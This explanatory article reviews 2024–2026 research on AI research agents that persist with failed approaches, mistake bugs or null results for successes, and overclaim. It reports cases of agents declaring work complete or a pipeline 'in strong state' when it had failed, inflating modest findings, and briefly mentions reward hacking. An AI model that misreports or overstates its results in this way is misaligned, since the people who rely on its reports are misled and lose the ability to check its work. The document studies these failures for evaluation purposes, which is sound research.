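# AI research agents that persist with failing approaches and overclaim their results

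## What do AI research agents do, and when do they persist or overclaim?

An AI research agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with software tools to carry out a research task over many steps. It plans experiments, writes and runs the code, reads the results and writes a paper about them, with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an agent if it picks its own next step within at least one stage of the research, and as a tool if a person directs every step. The AI Scientist, released in 2024 by the Japanese company Sakana AI, was one of the first systems to cover the whole process from idea to manuscript, and many others have followed.

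Two decades ago, a "robot scientist" was already running experiments to test hypotheses about yeast genes. But the older systems mostly searched narrow spaces and usually had some mechanism for checking each answer. A language model will attempt almost any question, and for most questions nobody has such a mechanism. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found agents that stayed with approaches that had failed, mistook bugs or empty results for successes, and wrote papers that claimed more than the agents' own files supported.

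### How a research agent works

In a small invented project, a researcher has a program that trains an image classifier, a model that sorts photographs into categories. The classifier correctly sorts about 81% of photographs it wasn't trained on. She asks an agent whether training on the easy photographs first and the hard ones later raises that figure. She tells it to run every comparison at least five times and to write up whatever it finds.

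A model on its own only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and control flow (some sources call it a harness). The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model outputs some reasoning and a tool call, such as one to open the training script. The scaffold opens the file, adds its contents to the text and sends everything back. Later calls might edit the script and start a training run, and the scaffold then returns either an accuracy or an error message. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is done, or when the run reaches a limit on steps, time or money. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes loops that run from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps.

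The text grows with every step, but each model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (pieces of text, each about three quarters of a word) that it can handle in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may use up the window, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Before that happens, the scaffold replaces the history with a compressed version. This is called compaction. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts compaction without a request from the user, sometimes in the middle of a chain of tool calls, according to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), a third-party guide. The model loses access to anything the compressed version leaves out, unless it is also saved in a file. If compaction removes "at least five times" from the classifier project's history, the agent may carry on with single runs without detecting the change.

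In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model use to answer a research question from an unpublished paper. The agents acknowledged the rules about how long to explore before writing, but later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to information the agents lost in compaction.

An agent can also start helper agents, each with an empty context and one job, such as searching the literature or checking a draft. In the six-day runs, one helper reviewed the paper as a conference referee would, seeing only the finished PDF and a review form. But Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five.

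Agents also often stop too early. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, most of them from US national laboratories. They relaunched each agent up to five times, until it judged its own submission complete. Each agent submitted a paper, the code behind it and the logs of its runs. The run log is the full record of an attempt, with every message, tool call, data file and output. For the classifier project, that might mean an eight-page paper and several hundred files.

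### What the agents can already do

The agents of late 2026 can do nearly all of the engineering this work requires. In the six-day runs, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 surveyed the literature, debugged rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues polled their collaborators, and nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the faults in 800 agent runs and attributed only 7.9% to engineering.

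Agents have gone further in theoretical work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of off-the-shelf agents a topic but no ideas, and within weeks had more notes, drafts and formal proofs than they could review in months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but this is their own account and much of the output remains unchecked. They also report that an Anthropic model raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line from about 42% to more than 66%. Mathematicians condensed the argument, and a version of it passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof and rejects any proof with a gap. The classifier project has no equivalent check, so a badly designed experiment runs to the end and produces a number that looks like any other.

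### Persistence, misreading and overclaiming

Suppose the agent trains the classifier five times without the trick and gets 81.2, 80.6, 81.5, 80.9 and 81.3, an average of 81.1. Five runs with the trick average 81.0. The agent brings in the hard photographs faster and gets 80.9. It changes its definition of "easy" and gets 81.2. After thirty more variants, the budget is nearly gone, every average is within a few tenths of 81, and the agent is still adjusting the schedule.

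An agent persists when it continues with an approach after its own results have given it good reason to stop, even though it could still try something else. Fei and colleagues label two forms of this: staying on a dead-end path instead of re-planning, and over-tweaking minor settings instead of widening the search. Much good research looks similar from outside, because new methods often fail until someone finds the right settings. Patience is justified when there is a specific reason to think the earlier tests were unfair and some result that would end the search. For example, an agent is being patient if it suspects its learning rate was too high, tests three lower ones and then stops, but it is persisting if it has tried thirty variants without such a reason.

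The remedy for a failing approach is to backtrack, which means abandoning it and returning to an earlier choice. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish this project-level backtracking from local corrections, such as rerunning an experiment or adding a robustness check. The same agent can both give up too early and persist too long. Their agents dropped ambitious ideas within hours, after small tests, and then kept to a weaker idea for days. Terminology varies, and Lee and colleagues use "insufficient backtracking" for agents that see they have missed a target and write up the shortfall instead of going back to fix it. Such an agent has stopped working on the problem, so counts of this behaviour and counts of persistence with a failing approach measure different things.

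Now suppose one of the variants scores 93. To rank the photographs by difficulty, the agent wrote code that reads the whole collection, including the photographs set aside for testing, and then trained the classifier on the ranked list. This overlap between training and test data, called a data leak, inflates the score. The agent records that easy-first ordering gives a gain of twelve points.

The leak is the kind of coding error that human researchers also make. If the agent had found it and rerun the experiment, it would only have lost time. Instead, it treated the result as a finding, when a jump of twelve points from reordering photographs should have made it check the code. This is a misread result, in which an agent mistakes a bug, a side effect of its own code or statistical noise for a finding.

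An agent can misread a result even when its code has no bugs. A null result, where an experiment finds no effect, is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. The five baseline scores above vary with a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. If the trick truly adds 0.2 points and the agent compares two runs with two runs, chance alone will move the difference by about 0.35 points, which will usually hide the effect. An agent that then concludes the trick is useless has misread its result.

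Finally, suppose that the agent fixes the leak and has little budget left, so it trains the classifier once with easy-first ordering and once without. Both runs use the same seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The classifier scores 81.2 without the ordering and 81.6 with it. The agent writes in the abstract, "Easy-first ordering improves accuracy."

With a standard deviation of 0.35 per run, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.35 × √2, or 0.5. A useless trick would therefore score at least 0.4 points higher about one time in five. Sharing a seed may remove some of that noise, but one pair of runs cannot show how much. The files support a sentence such as "in a single run the trick scored 0.4 points higher, which is within the normal variation between runs." The agent overclaimed, which means it stated a stronger conclusion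 than the evidence it produced supports. It did not fabricate its results, since both numbers are real and fabrication means reporting a number or an experiment that never existed.

Overclaiming in this sense does not imply an intent to deceive, as lying does. A reader can establish it from the sentence and the files alone, and the verdict is the same whether the model misjudged the noise, lost track of the instruction about five runs or produced the abstract that papers of this type usually have. The model's own account of its reasoning would not settle which of these happened. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites evidence that a model's stated reasoning need not match the process behind its answer, even where it has no incentive to deceive. Some of the literature still uses moral words. Lee and colleagues call a submission "not honest" when it fails their integrity check, which compares the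 paper with the code and logs behind it, so the term describes a mismatch between documents.

### Why the paper alone is not enough

A reader who has only the paper on easy-first ordering could object to the single run, if the paper reports it. That reader could not see the leak, which is in a few lines of the data-loading code, or the thirty failed variants, which are in the run log. If the paper instead describes the five runs per comparison that the researcher asked for, only the missing output files show otherwise. Fei and colleagues say that many failures leave no trace in the report, because they are disagreements between the report and the files on disk.

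In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model audit the work of research agents for flaws such as data leakage and selective reporting. When the auditor saw only the paper, its yes-or-no verdicts were right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also saw the logs and code, they were right 74% of the time.

Sometimes a paper's reported results are recognizably impossible. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes how, in the same research, one system reported accuracies of 95% and even 100% on data in which the researchers had deliberately planted errors. With a fifth of the test labels flipped, even a perfect classifier would score only about 80%. The researchers could tell that the reported accuracies were impossible because they had set this limit themselves, but an ordinary reader rarely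 knows what the limit is.

Code without logs is only partial evidence of what an agent did, since a repository may contain a sound method that never ran. *Beyond the Text* (2026) therefore proposes auditing both the code and the evidence from executing it. Much of the field does not publish enough for such an audit. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

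### How researchers grade the work

The easiest method is to give the agent a task with a fixed measure, such as accuracy on hidden test data, and have a program compute the score. MLE-Bench, for instance, tests agents on 75 past data-science competitions. Such scores are objective and easy to repeat, but they only work for questions that a number can settle, and they don't show how the agent got its result. If the classifier agent's leak reached the scoring data, its 93 would earn a top score. Scoring well without doing what the measure was meant to check is called reward hacking, and training can encourage it.

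Developers can test an agent's work on open-ended questions through blind peer review, by submitting its paper to a conference whose reviewers don't know what wrote it. Undark reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, an Autoscience Institute system that had varying amounts of human help. Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review a poor measure. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers don't have to verify every detail, and a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. The main problem is that reviewers mostly read the paper, where persistence with failing approaches and overclaiming are hardest to see.

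The remaining method is to have experts or automated judges review the work with access to its files. In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent tackles the question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the result while the evaluation team reads the logs. The graders know the question thoroughly, but they also know that a machine wrote the answer, and they may prefer their own approach. This process is so slow that the study covered only two papers.

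Automated judges allow larger samples. Lee and colleagues had scientists set the conditions that a good follow-up must meet, then had a judge model check 135 submissions against them with access to the paper, code and logs. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents tested, and it did best. Lee and colleagues examined the judge's reliability, but its dual role could still affect comparisons between agents.

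Fei and colleagues compared their judge with human experts on 50 runs and found good agreement overall, but they warn that their counts still include an unknown share of judge error. The error is probably uneven across labels, because it is fairly easy to establish that a report contradicts its own code, whereas deciding that an agent should have given up sooner takes judgment. Fei and colleagues treat their persistence labels as less certain for that reason.

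## Do agents keep working on approaches that have failed?

They often do, but the same agents also drop promising ideas after one weak test. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) turned five papers from 2025 AI conferences into research tasks. They kept the datasets, scoring scripts and baselines (the older methods each paper set out to beat) from each paper's code, but removed the paper's own method. The agent had to invent a method that beat the best baseline. One task was to teach a model new categories without erasing the old ones, and another was to split materials-science text into tokens. The five tasks had 39 sub-tasks in total, most of which applied a method to a different dataset or setting.

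The main agent ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It made three attempts at each of five tasks. It beat the baseline in one of these 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In the successful run, it developed a method for explaining what drives a model's predictions on time series. This method scored 0.589 on one of the task's two measures, compared with 0.463 for the method in the original paper. But the agent's average over three attempts was below the baseline on all five tasks, even though the baselines were in its starting folder.

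The agents' scores levelled off after about nine hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agents spent much of the extra time on retries and did no better. They also kept returning to the same ideas. In more than 20 runs on the task of learning new categories, every method combined small add-on weight matrices with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the old categories. The agents gave these near-copies separate names, such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA.

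### A pipeline "in strong state"

The clearest case of misplaced confidence comes from a task in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to move a simulated body by trial and error. The program stores its past experience and trains on it again. The original paper's method adds synthetic experience from a trained generator. The score is the average return, or the average total reward the program collects per attempt. The baseline scored 3,395 and the paper's method scored about 4,100.

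In this run, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the paper's method. The agent restated it correctly and started coding. At message 5,245 it wrote that returns "should improve substantially", when they were close to zero. At message 7,237 it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state", when the average return was about 17. The store of synthetic experience was empty at every checkpoint because the generator never produced anything. Each optimistic message followed a code change or a job launch, not a test. The final return was 71.

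The idea in this run was sound, since it was the published method, but the agent's code had failed. Switching to another idea would also have been a mistake. The agent needed to check whether the store contained anything. Garikaparthi and colleagues observed a subtler form of this habit across many other runs. When intermediate results were poor, agents blamed the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) or too little training, and did not question the approach.

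Agents made similar mistakes about single jobs. In one run, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, training crashed and the log file stopped growing at 12:57. The agent checked the file six times between 20:46 and 22:13, and its timestamp and size never changed. The agent noted that the timestamp was stuck, suggested that the output might be buffered, and kept waiting. In another run, an agent launched three training jobs in parallel, took their empty logs as a sign of failure, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Neither agent ran a check that could distinguish a crashed job from a slow one.

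Engineering trouble explains much of this. Even when given the original paper's idea, the agents mostly scored below the baselines, so Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution limited them more than a lack of ideas did. By mid-2026, engineering was much less of an obstacle.

### Six days on two unpublished questions

The Claude Opus 4.8 agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering, so their six-day runs show more clearly how agents decide when to give up. The two research questions came from NeurIPS submissions. One team, with members at the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and adjusted as directions in its weights. The other, at the University of Toronto, wanted an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, that would go off when a change in the data made the model less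 accurate but not when the change was harmless.

The original authors rejected both results. David Africa gave the personality paper a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper a 1. Both complained of badly motivated experiments and impenetrable writing. Kirgis and colleagues concede that blind reviewers might have been more lenient, but they consider the papers clearly poor and invite other experts to judge. For now, outsiders can do that only for the personality question, because the Toronto team's paper, the matching agent paper and the detailed logs are still private.

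The agent on the personality question planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. A quick test of one method gave some positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had aimed to show that a trait trained into a model carries over to behaviour outside the training. An early test found no such effect, and the agent dropped the claim. It then used its computing time to repeat the negative finding on models of several sizes from two families.

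A helper agent acting as referee scored the first draft 3 out of 10. The main agent ran the stronger experiments that the referee demanded, and one of them, a fair comparison with a rival technique, overturned the paper's main claim. After the organisers extended the deadline by 24 hours, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded this and finished, having used just over a third of its token budget.

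The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed the goal, wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind requested could exist, and never changed its approach again. This is close to the "insufficient backtracking" that Lee and colleagues describe. The paper went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". The agent submitted its final draft with 59% of its API budget unspent.

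Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Both agents made local corrections, and the one on the personality question even gave up a headline claim. But Kirgis and colleagues found that neither backtracked at the level of the project. The nine-hour test at the end of the personality run came closest to this, but by then there was no time to build a paper on it. Either agent could have used its tools to restart by giving the question to a helper that knew nothing of the failed attempts. They rarely used helpers this way, although both routinely used them for other jobs.

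#### Honest reporting of a weak result

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better. Before the runs, seven of eleven collaborators had expected selective reporting or something close to it. Instead, the agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the results contradicted them. A second tabular model seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative result, which would have given it a more interesting paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

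The TabPFN paper still overclaimed. The agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" in his review. He also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so the agent was probably right to drop them. Its mistake was to generalize from their failure instead of looking for others, which it had the time and money to do.

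#### Objections and replies

The task itself may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative paper, because it had to submit something and the instructions gave it no way to report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a human researcher could have backtracked much earlier, while there was still time to try something else. That is a fair reply about the first two days, but it doesn't explain why the agent kept polishing the negative result afterwards. A run in which the agent was allowed to submit nothing would help to show whether the submission requirement was the reason.

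The scaffold may also have contributed to this behavior. A bug in OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold used for the main runs, kept crashing the agents' sessions. Each crash was fixed by resetting the session and pointing the agent back to its files, which lost some of the agent's accumulated context. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personality run. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the two runs failed in the same ways despite this difference, but that is weak evidence because there was only one run per question.

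Kirgis and colleagues' better reply was to repeat the TabPFN experiment with another model and scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It tried one hypothesis after another and scaled up a candidate only when most of the money was gone, so its tests were again too small. It did register its hypotheses in advance, find a real dataset with shifted data and report a negative finding honestly. Kirgis and colleagues say the run reproduced nearly all the failures, though they report no grade from the Toronto authors. The run looks different on persistence, however, because the agent kept switching hypotheses until it could no longer afford a proper test.

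In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss their team's potential bias. The core team is known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, and the study required judgment at every step, from choosing the papers to reading the logs. The team recruited collaborators with other views and wants "adversarial collaborators" in future rounds. The collaborators still disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents committed too early to one belief. A reader of the post objected that deciding when to stop exploring or call in a reviewer depends on the scaffold as much as the model, an objection the Codex run only partly addresses.

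All of this evidence comes from five runs, including two pilots, on two research questions. The failures recurred in every run, but five is too few to estimate a rate. In Fei and colleagues' much larger sample, anchoring on an approach and stopping early made up only a small share of the failures.

### Why quitting early and holding on are both errors

It may seem odd that one agent can be both too quick to quit and too slow. A short calculation shows how the two mistakes are related. Let *p* be the probability, before any test, that an approach works. Let *d* be the chance that a single run shows the effect if the approach does work. Suppose the runs are independent and a useless approach never looks good by luck. After *n* runs that show nothing, the probability that the approach works is:

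*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)]

If an approach has an even chance of working (*p* = 0.5) and each small experiment has *d* = 0.3, the probability that the approach works falls to 0.35 / 0.85, or 0.41, after one null result and to 0.05 after eight. An agent that rules the approach out after one null result has lowered its estimate too far, while an agent that is still adjusting the approach after eight has not lowered its estimate enough.

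When the first idea's probability has fallen to 0.41, it can still make sense to try another idea next, especially one with a probability of 0.5. But it is a mistake to treat the first idea as refuted and never come back to it. A better experiment can also replace several small ones. With *d* = 0.8, one null result lowers the probability to 0.17, about as far as four or five null results from the small runs would. The agents on the two NeurIPS questions could have paid for larger tests, since both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

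The formula also applies to the replay-buffer run. An experiment whose generator produces nothing cannot show that the method works, so *d* is zero and the probability stays at 0.5 however often the agent repeats it. The low returns were strong evidence of a bug but not of a flaw in the published method. Similarly, repeated tests on the same hand-picked data aren't independent, so eight of them may carry little more information than one or two.

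But few research ideas start with an even chance. If *p* is 0.1, one null result lowers it to 0.07, and dropping the idea looks much more sensible. So whether an agent gave up too early depends partly on how good its initial idea was. Africa and Nguyen both found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, which is some reason to think those hypotheses deserved a better test.

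Other developers have run into both errors. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), about a research environment for agents called Station, includes a prompt that has each agent review its recent experiments. The agent must check whether it has changed direction after a few failures without understanding them, or has stuck to one class of methods and kept documenting a futile approach. It then writes itself a policy for when to change course. The prompt's designers evidently thought agents needed a warning against both errors, though the prompt doesn't measure how often either occurs.

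### Controlled tests

In a real project, nobody knows for certain whether an abandoned approach would have worked. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building small tasks in which they control what fails and when.

#### Agents that recognise a dead end and stay

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a question, a search tool and a budget of eight actions. In some trials the tool was broken and returned irrelevant paragraphs every time. In others it recovered after one to three failures, so quitting at the first bad result would also be a mistake. After each result, the experimenters asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, without letting the answer affect the run.

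Every model whose judgments the experimenters recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of the questions. On the rest, they searched until the budget ran out. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the scaffold forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

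Zhang and colleagues then tried to get the agents to stop. A stopping rule in the prompt worked at most partly. The smaller models didn't stop in response to a running count of useless results. When these models knew their budget, they waited until the last moment to answer, so doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The reliable fix was a scaffold that, after five useless results, left answering as the only option. With this rule, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success across working and broken tools rose from 50% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, stopped partly in response to the evidence, without any prompting.

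*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Telling the models not to repeat the call had no clear effect, but software that blocked the repeated text cut exact repeats from 31% of failed actions to 8%.

A question with eight searches is a much smaller task than a six-day project, but the result resembles what happened in the NeurIPS runs, where the agents kept revising papers that their reviewer kept rejecting. It also suggests that judging each result better would not be enough to make agents drop a failed approach, since the agents in this experiment already judged the results correctly.

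#### Sunk costs

People often continue with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, a tendency called the sunk-cost fallacy. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested agents for a similar tendency. They gave an agent a false record of ten fruitless search steps, as if it had just taken them, and measured whether it then switched to a productive line of search. For comparison, they gave the same agent a neutral history of the same length.

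After the neutral history, eight of the nine models switched every time. After the dead-end history, Claude Opus 5 switched 15 percentage points less often and GPT-5.6 Sol 5 points less. Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, switched 63.5 points less often, while MiniMax M2.5 switched just as often as before. So most current models still switched in most trials, but the failed work made some of them less likely to. The length of the history cannot explain the difference.

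Whether Xiao and Yu described the failed work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference. Personal responsibility for the original decision plays a large role in classic explanations of the human fallacy. In these agents, the effect may occur simply because a context full of one kind of step makes another step of that kind more likely.

Models do much better in experiments that put sunk costs into a written scenario. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, had OpenAI's o4-mini play a financial executive with $20 million to divide between two company divisions. The model gave the division it had funded earlier an average of $4.65 million if that division had done badly and $14.41 million if it had done well. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) likewise reports no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B under any condition.

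But social setting mattered in the investment game. Two copies of o4-mini that discussed the decision as equals put more money into the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy was in charge and the other only advised. A model that handles the textbook problem correctly on its own may therefore still persist in other settings, and research agents increasingly work in groups.

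#### Repeating the same step

The simplest form of persistence is a loop, in which an agent repeats the same tool call and gets the same result. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when the scaffold compresses an agent's history to save space. The small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with a compressed history.

To find out why, they took 300 compressed histories and deleted the record of the latest tool call. The model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was left in. Forgetting therefore explains some of the repetition, but not all of it. In about a quarter of the compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that was still recorded verbatim in its context.

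Agents also fail more often in runs where they loop. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the rest. Harder tasks may cause both the looping and the failure, so the gap doesn't show how much the loops contribute to failure. *TIDE* (2026) reports that the largest models it covers almost never loop in its five test environments.

The problem can return on harder tasks. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), where models must follow links from one Wikipedia page to reach another, Gemini 3 Pro recovered from 62% of its loops on easy tasks. On the hardest tasks, the best recovery rates were 10% and 12%.

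Counting exact repetitions misses much of the persistence with failed approaches in research agents. An agent that trains thirty variants of a failed method changes a setting each time, so no two calls are identical and a loop detector doesn't flag them. Run length is no better a measure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 coding agents and finds that, on the same task, the agents that succeed take more steps than those that fail.

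## Do agents mistake bugs and null results for successes?

Agents do make this mistake, and the message that ends a run gives little help in spotting it. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 97 scientific tasks, each with fixed data and a fixed list of files to hand in. In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound, in which a scientist has already outlined the gap. It must measure each gap, work out how far the cells moved, compare two groups, and hand in a script, two tables, two plots and a report. Other tasks come from areas such as quantum chemistry and molecular simulation.

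A grading program scored each submission from 0 to 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the criteria that required interpretation. A run passed only if it scored at least 99.9. Ten of the twelve models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a total of 970 runs. Of these, 849 failed, and 641 of the failures (75.5%) ended with a message worded as if the work were complete. Only 13 ended with a message that the work was still in progress.

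Of the runs that passed, 90.1% ended with a claim of completion. About 14.5% of the runs that ended with such a claim passed, compared with 12.5% of all 970 runs, so the claim is very weak evidence that a run passed.

The 75.5% may overstate how often agents mistake failure for success. Su and colleagues searched the messages for wording that signals completion, so a message that announced a finished analysis and then admitted to a missing file could count as a claim of completion. The pass mark is also strict. In electrochemistry, the best average score was 94.9, yet no agent passed any task. An agent that overlooks the last 5% of a task and says it has finished has made a smaller mistake than one that takes a failed experiment for a discovery. But completion language also appeared in 61.2% of the runs that scored below 50, where the work was clearly bad.

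Pass rates in Claude Code ranged from 3.1% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to 20.6% for xAI's Grok 4.6, with Claude Opus 5 at 17.5%. Su and colleagues pooled the closing messages of all ten models, so their figures don't show whether the better models make fewer false claims.

Error messages did not indicate which runs would fail, either. At least one tool call returned an error in 80.7% of failed runs and 94.2% of successful ones. Agents often recover from faults that produce an error message, but faults that produce a plausible number instead are harder to notice.

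### Four attempts at a research paper

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe several such faults in detail. They built a pipeline of six agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a shared folder for their files:

1. The idea agent combined two published papers into a new research idea.
2. The hypothesis agent turned the idea into claims that an experiment could refute.
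3. The planning agent wrote step-by-step instructions for the experiments.
4. The evaluation agent judged whether the results tested the hypothesis.
5. The revision agent decided what to change after a failure.
6. The outlining agent planned the paper.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments between the third and fourth stages and drafted the paper at the end. People helped choose the ideas, ended most failing experiments and toned down the claims in the drafts. Four ideas reached the experimental stage, and three failed.

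One idea was to train programs to work out an unfamiliar partner's signals in the card game Hanabi. Claude Code tried to fit the whole project into one file and produced only a skeleton of it. It also kept returning to an outdated version of the Hanabi software, even after it was told to use another. The project never reached a proper experiment.

Another idea was to plan by tree search through a learned model of an unpredictable environment. Outside experts warned that this would need a lot of computing power, but the pipeline still recommended it for six hours on one GPU. The code completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour. Claude Code then replaced the tree search, the main idea, with a simpler standard method.

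A third project concerned world models, networks that learn to predict the next images a program will receive. They usually learn by reconstructing each image pixel by pixel, but the project proposed comparing a vision-language model's representations of the images instead. Claude Code first had to rebuild Dreamer, an existing system that served as the baseline. It passed zeros in place of the real rewards, so the part of Dreamer that estimates future reward had nothing to learn from. Another line of code cut off the learning signal from the new image comparison, so the new method could not work either. The baseline scored 95% below its established results, but the agents still went on to test the hypothesis.

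The successful project was about jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety training. The agents proposed that a jailbreak would make a model's answers vary in meaning from one attempt to the next, so a program could detect it by measuring this variation. The detector missed 85–98% of harmful prompts. Well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words each time, so the detector classified the prompts as safe. The revision agent turned the project into a study of why the method fails. Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper along with 47 others from 254 valid submissions. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept.

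This was a sensible use of a null result. Simpler detectors did better on the same prompts, so the test could have shown an effect.

Even so, the paper needed human correction. Some outputs were degenerate and some results were not statistically significant, but no agent flagged this until a person stepped in. The first automated draft emphasised the positive findings. Trehan and Chopra call this habit "overexcitement", and they saw it in other write-ups too, where Claude Code described modest work as the first of its kind or as a "seminal" contribution. They attribute the problem partly to the agents that judged the results relying on reports written during the experiments instead of the raw logs, so an error in a report could pass into the evaluation.

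Four projects are too few to show how often any of this happens, and Trehan and Chopra did not count the failures. The models they used date from 2025, and Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. The cases still help explain how false successes happen.

### Three routes to a false success

An agent can wrongly conclude that it succeeded because a bug raised the score, because its check was too weak to catch a failure, or because it interpreted a null result as support. Testing for each of these errors takes little effort, but no single test covers all three.

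#### A bug that raises the score

In the invented classifier project, the easy-first method scored 93 because the test photographs had leaked into the training data. The agent could have exposed the leak by shuffling the category labels across the whole collection, then training and scoring the classifier as usual. Shuffled labels have no relation to the photographs, so with ten equally common categories, the classifier would score about 10% if the pipeline were sound. With a leak, it can memorise the random labels of the test photographs and score far higher.

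The agent has to shuffle the labels before any of its own code runs. If it first builds the leaky training list and then shuffles the labels on that list, the classifier memorises labels that no longer match the ones used for scoring, so the score falls to chance and the leak stays hidden.

A bug can also make a new method look good by weakening the baseline it is compared with. The rebuilt Dreamer scored 95% below its usual results, so almost any working method would have beaten it. The right test was to run the baseline alone and compare its score with the published one before testing anything new. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the bug.

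Sometimes the score is correct but the agent's explanation for it is wrong. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave agents a physics simulation in which a particle passes a light detector buried in ice. The agents had to use the arrival times of the photons to identify the particle as a muon or an electron. A muon travels in a straight line and produces a sharp first burst of light, while an electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light is more spread out in time. One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first, which at 10 metres was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

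Three of the five Claude Opus 4.6 agents that received only the open question measured a slightly different quantity, the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own duration. At 10 metres, the share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that the electron's compact shower produces a sharper first burst, but the opposite is true. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons as muon events, so a few late photons lengthen the event and most of the others fall within its first quarter.

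Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the mistake here, because the difference between the particles was real. Recalculating with a fixed one-nanosecond window would have, but none of the three agents did this. Another warning in their data was that at 25 metres, where both particles leave only about four photons, the two shares were equal at 0.51.

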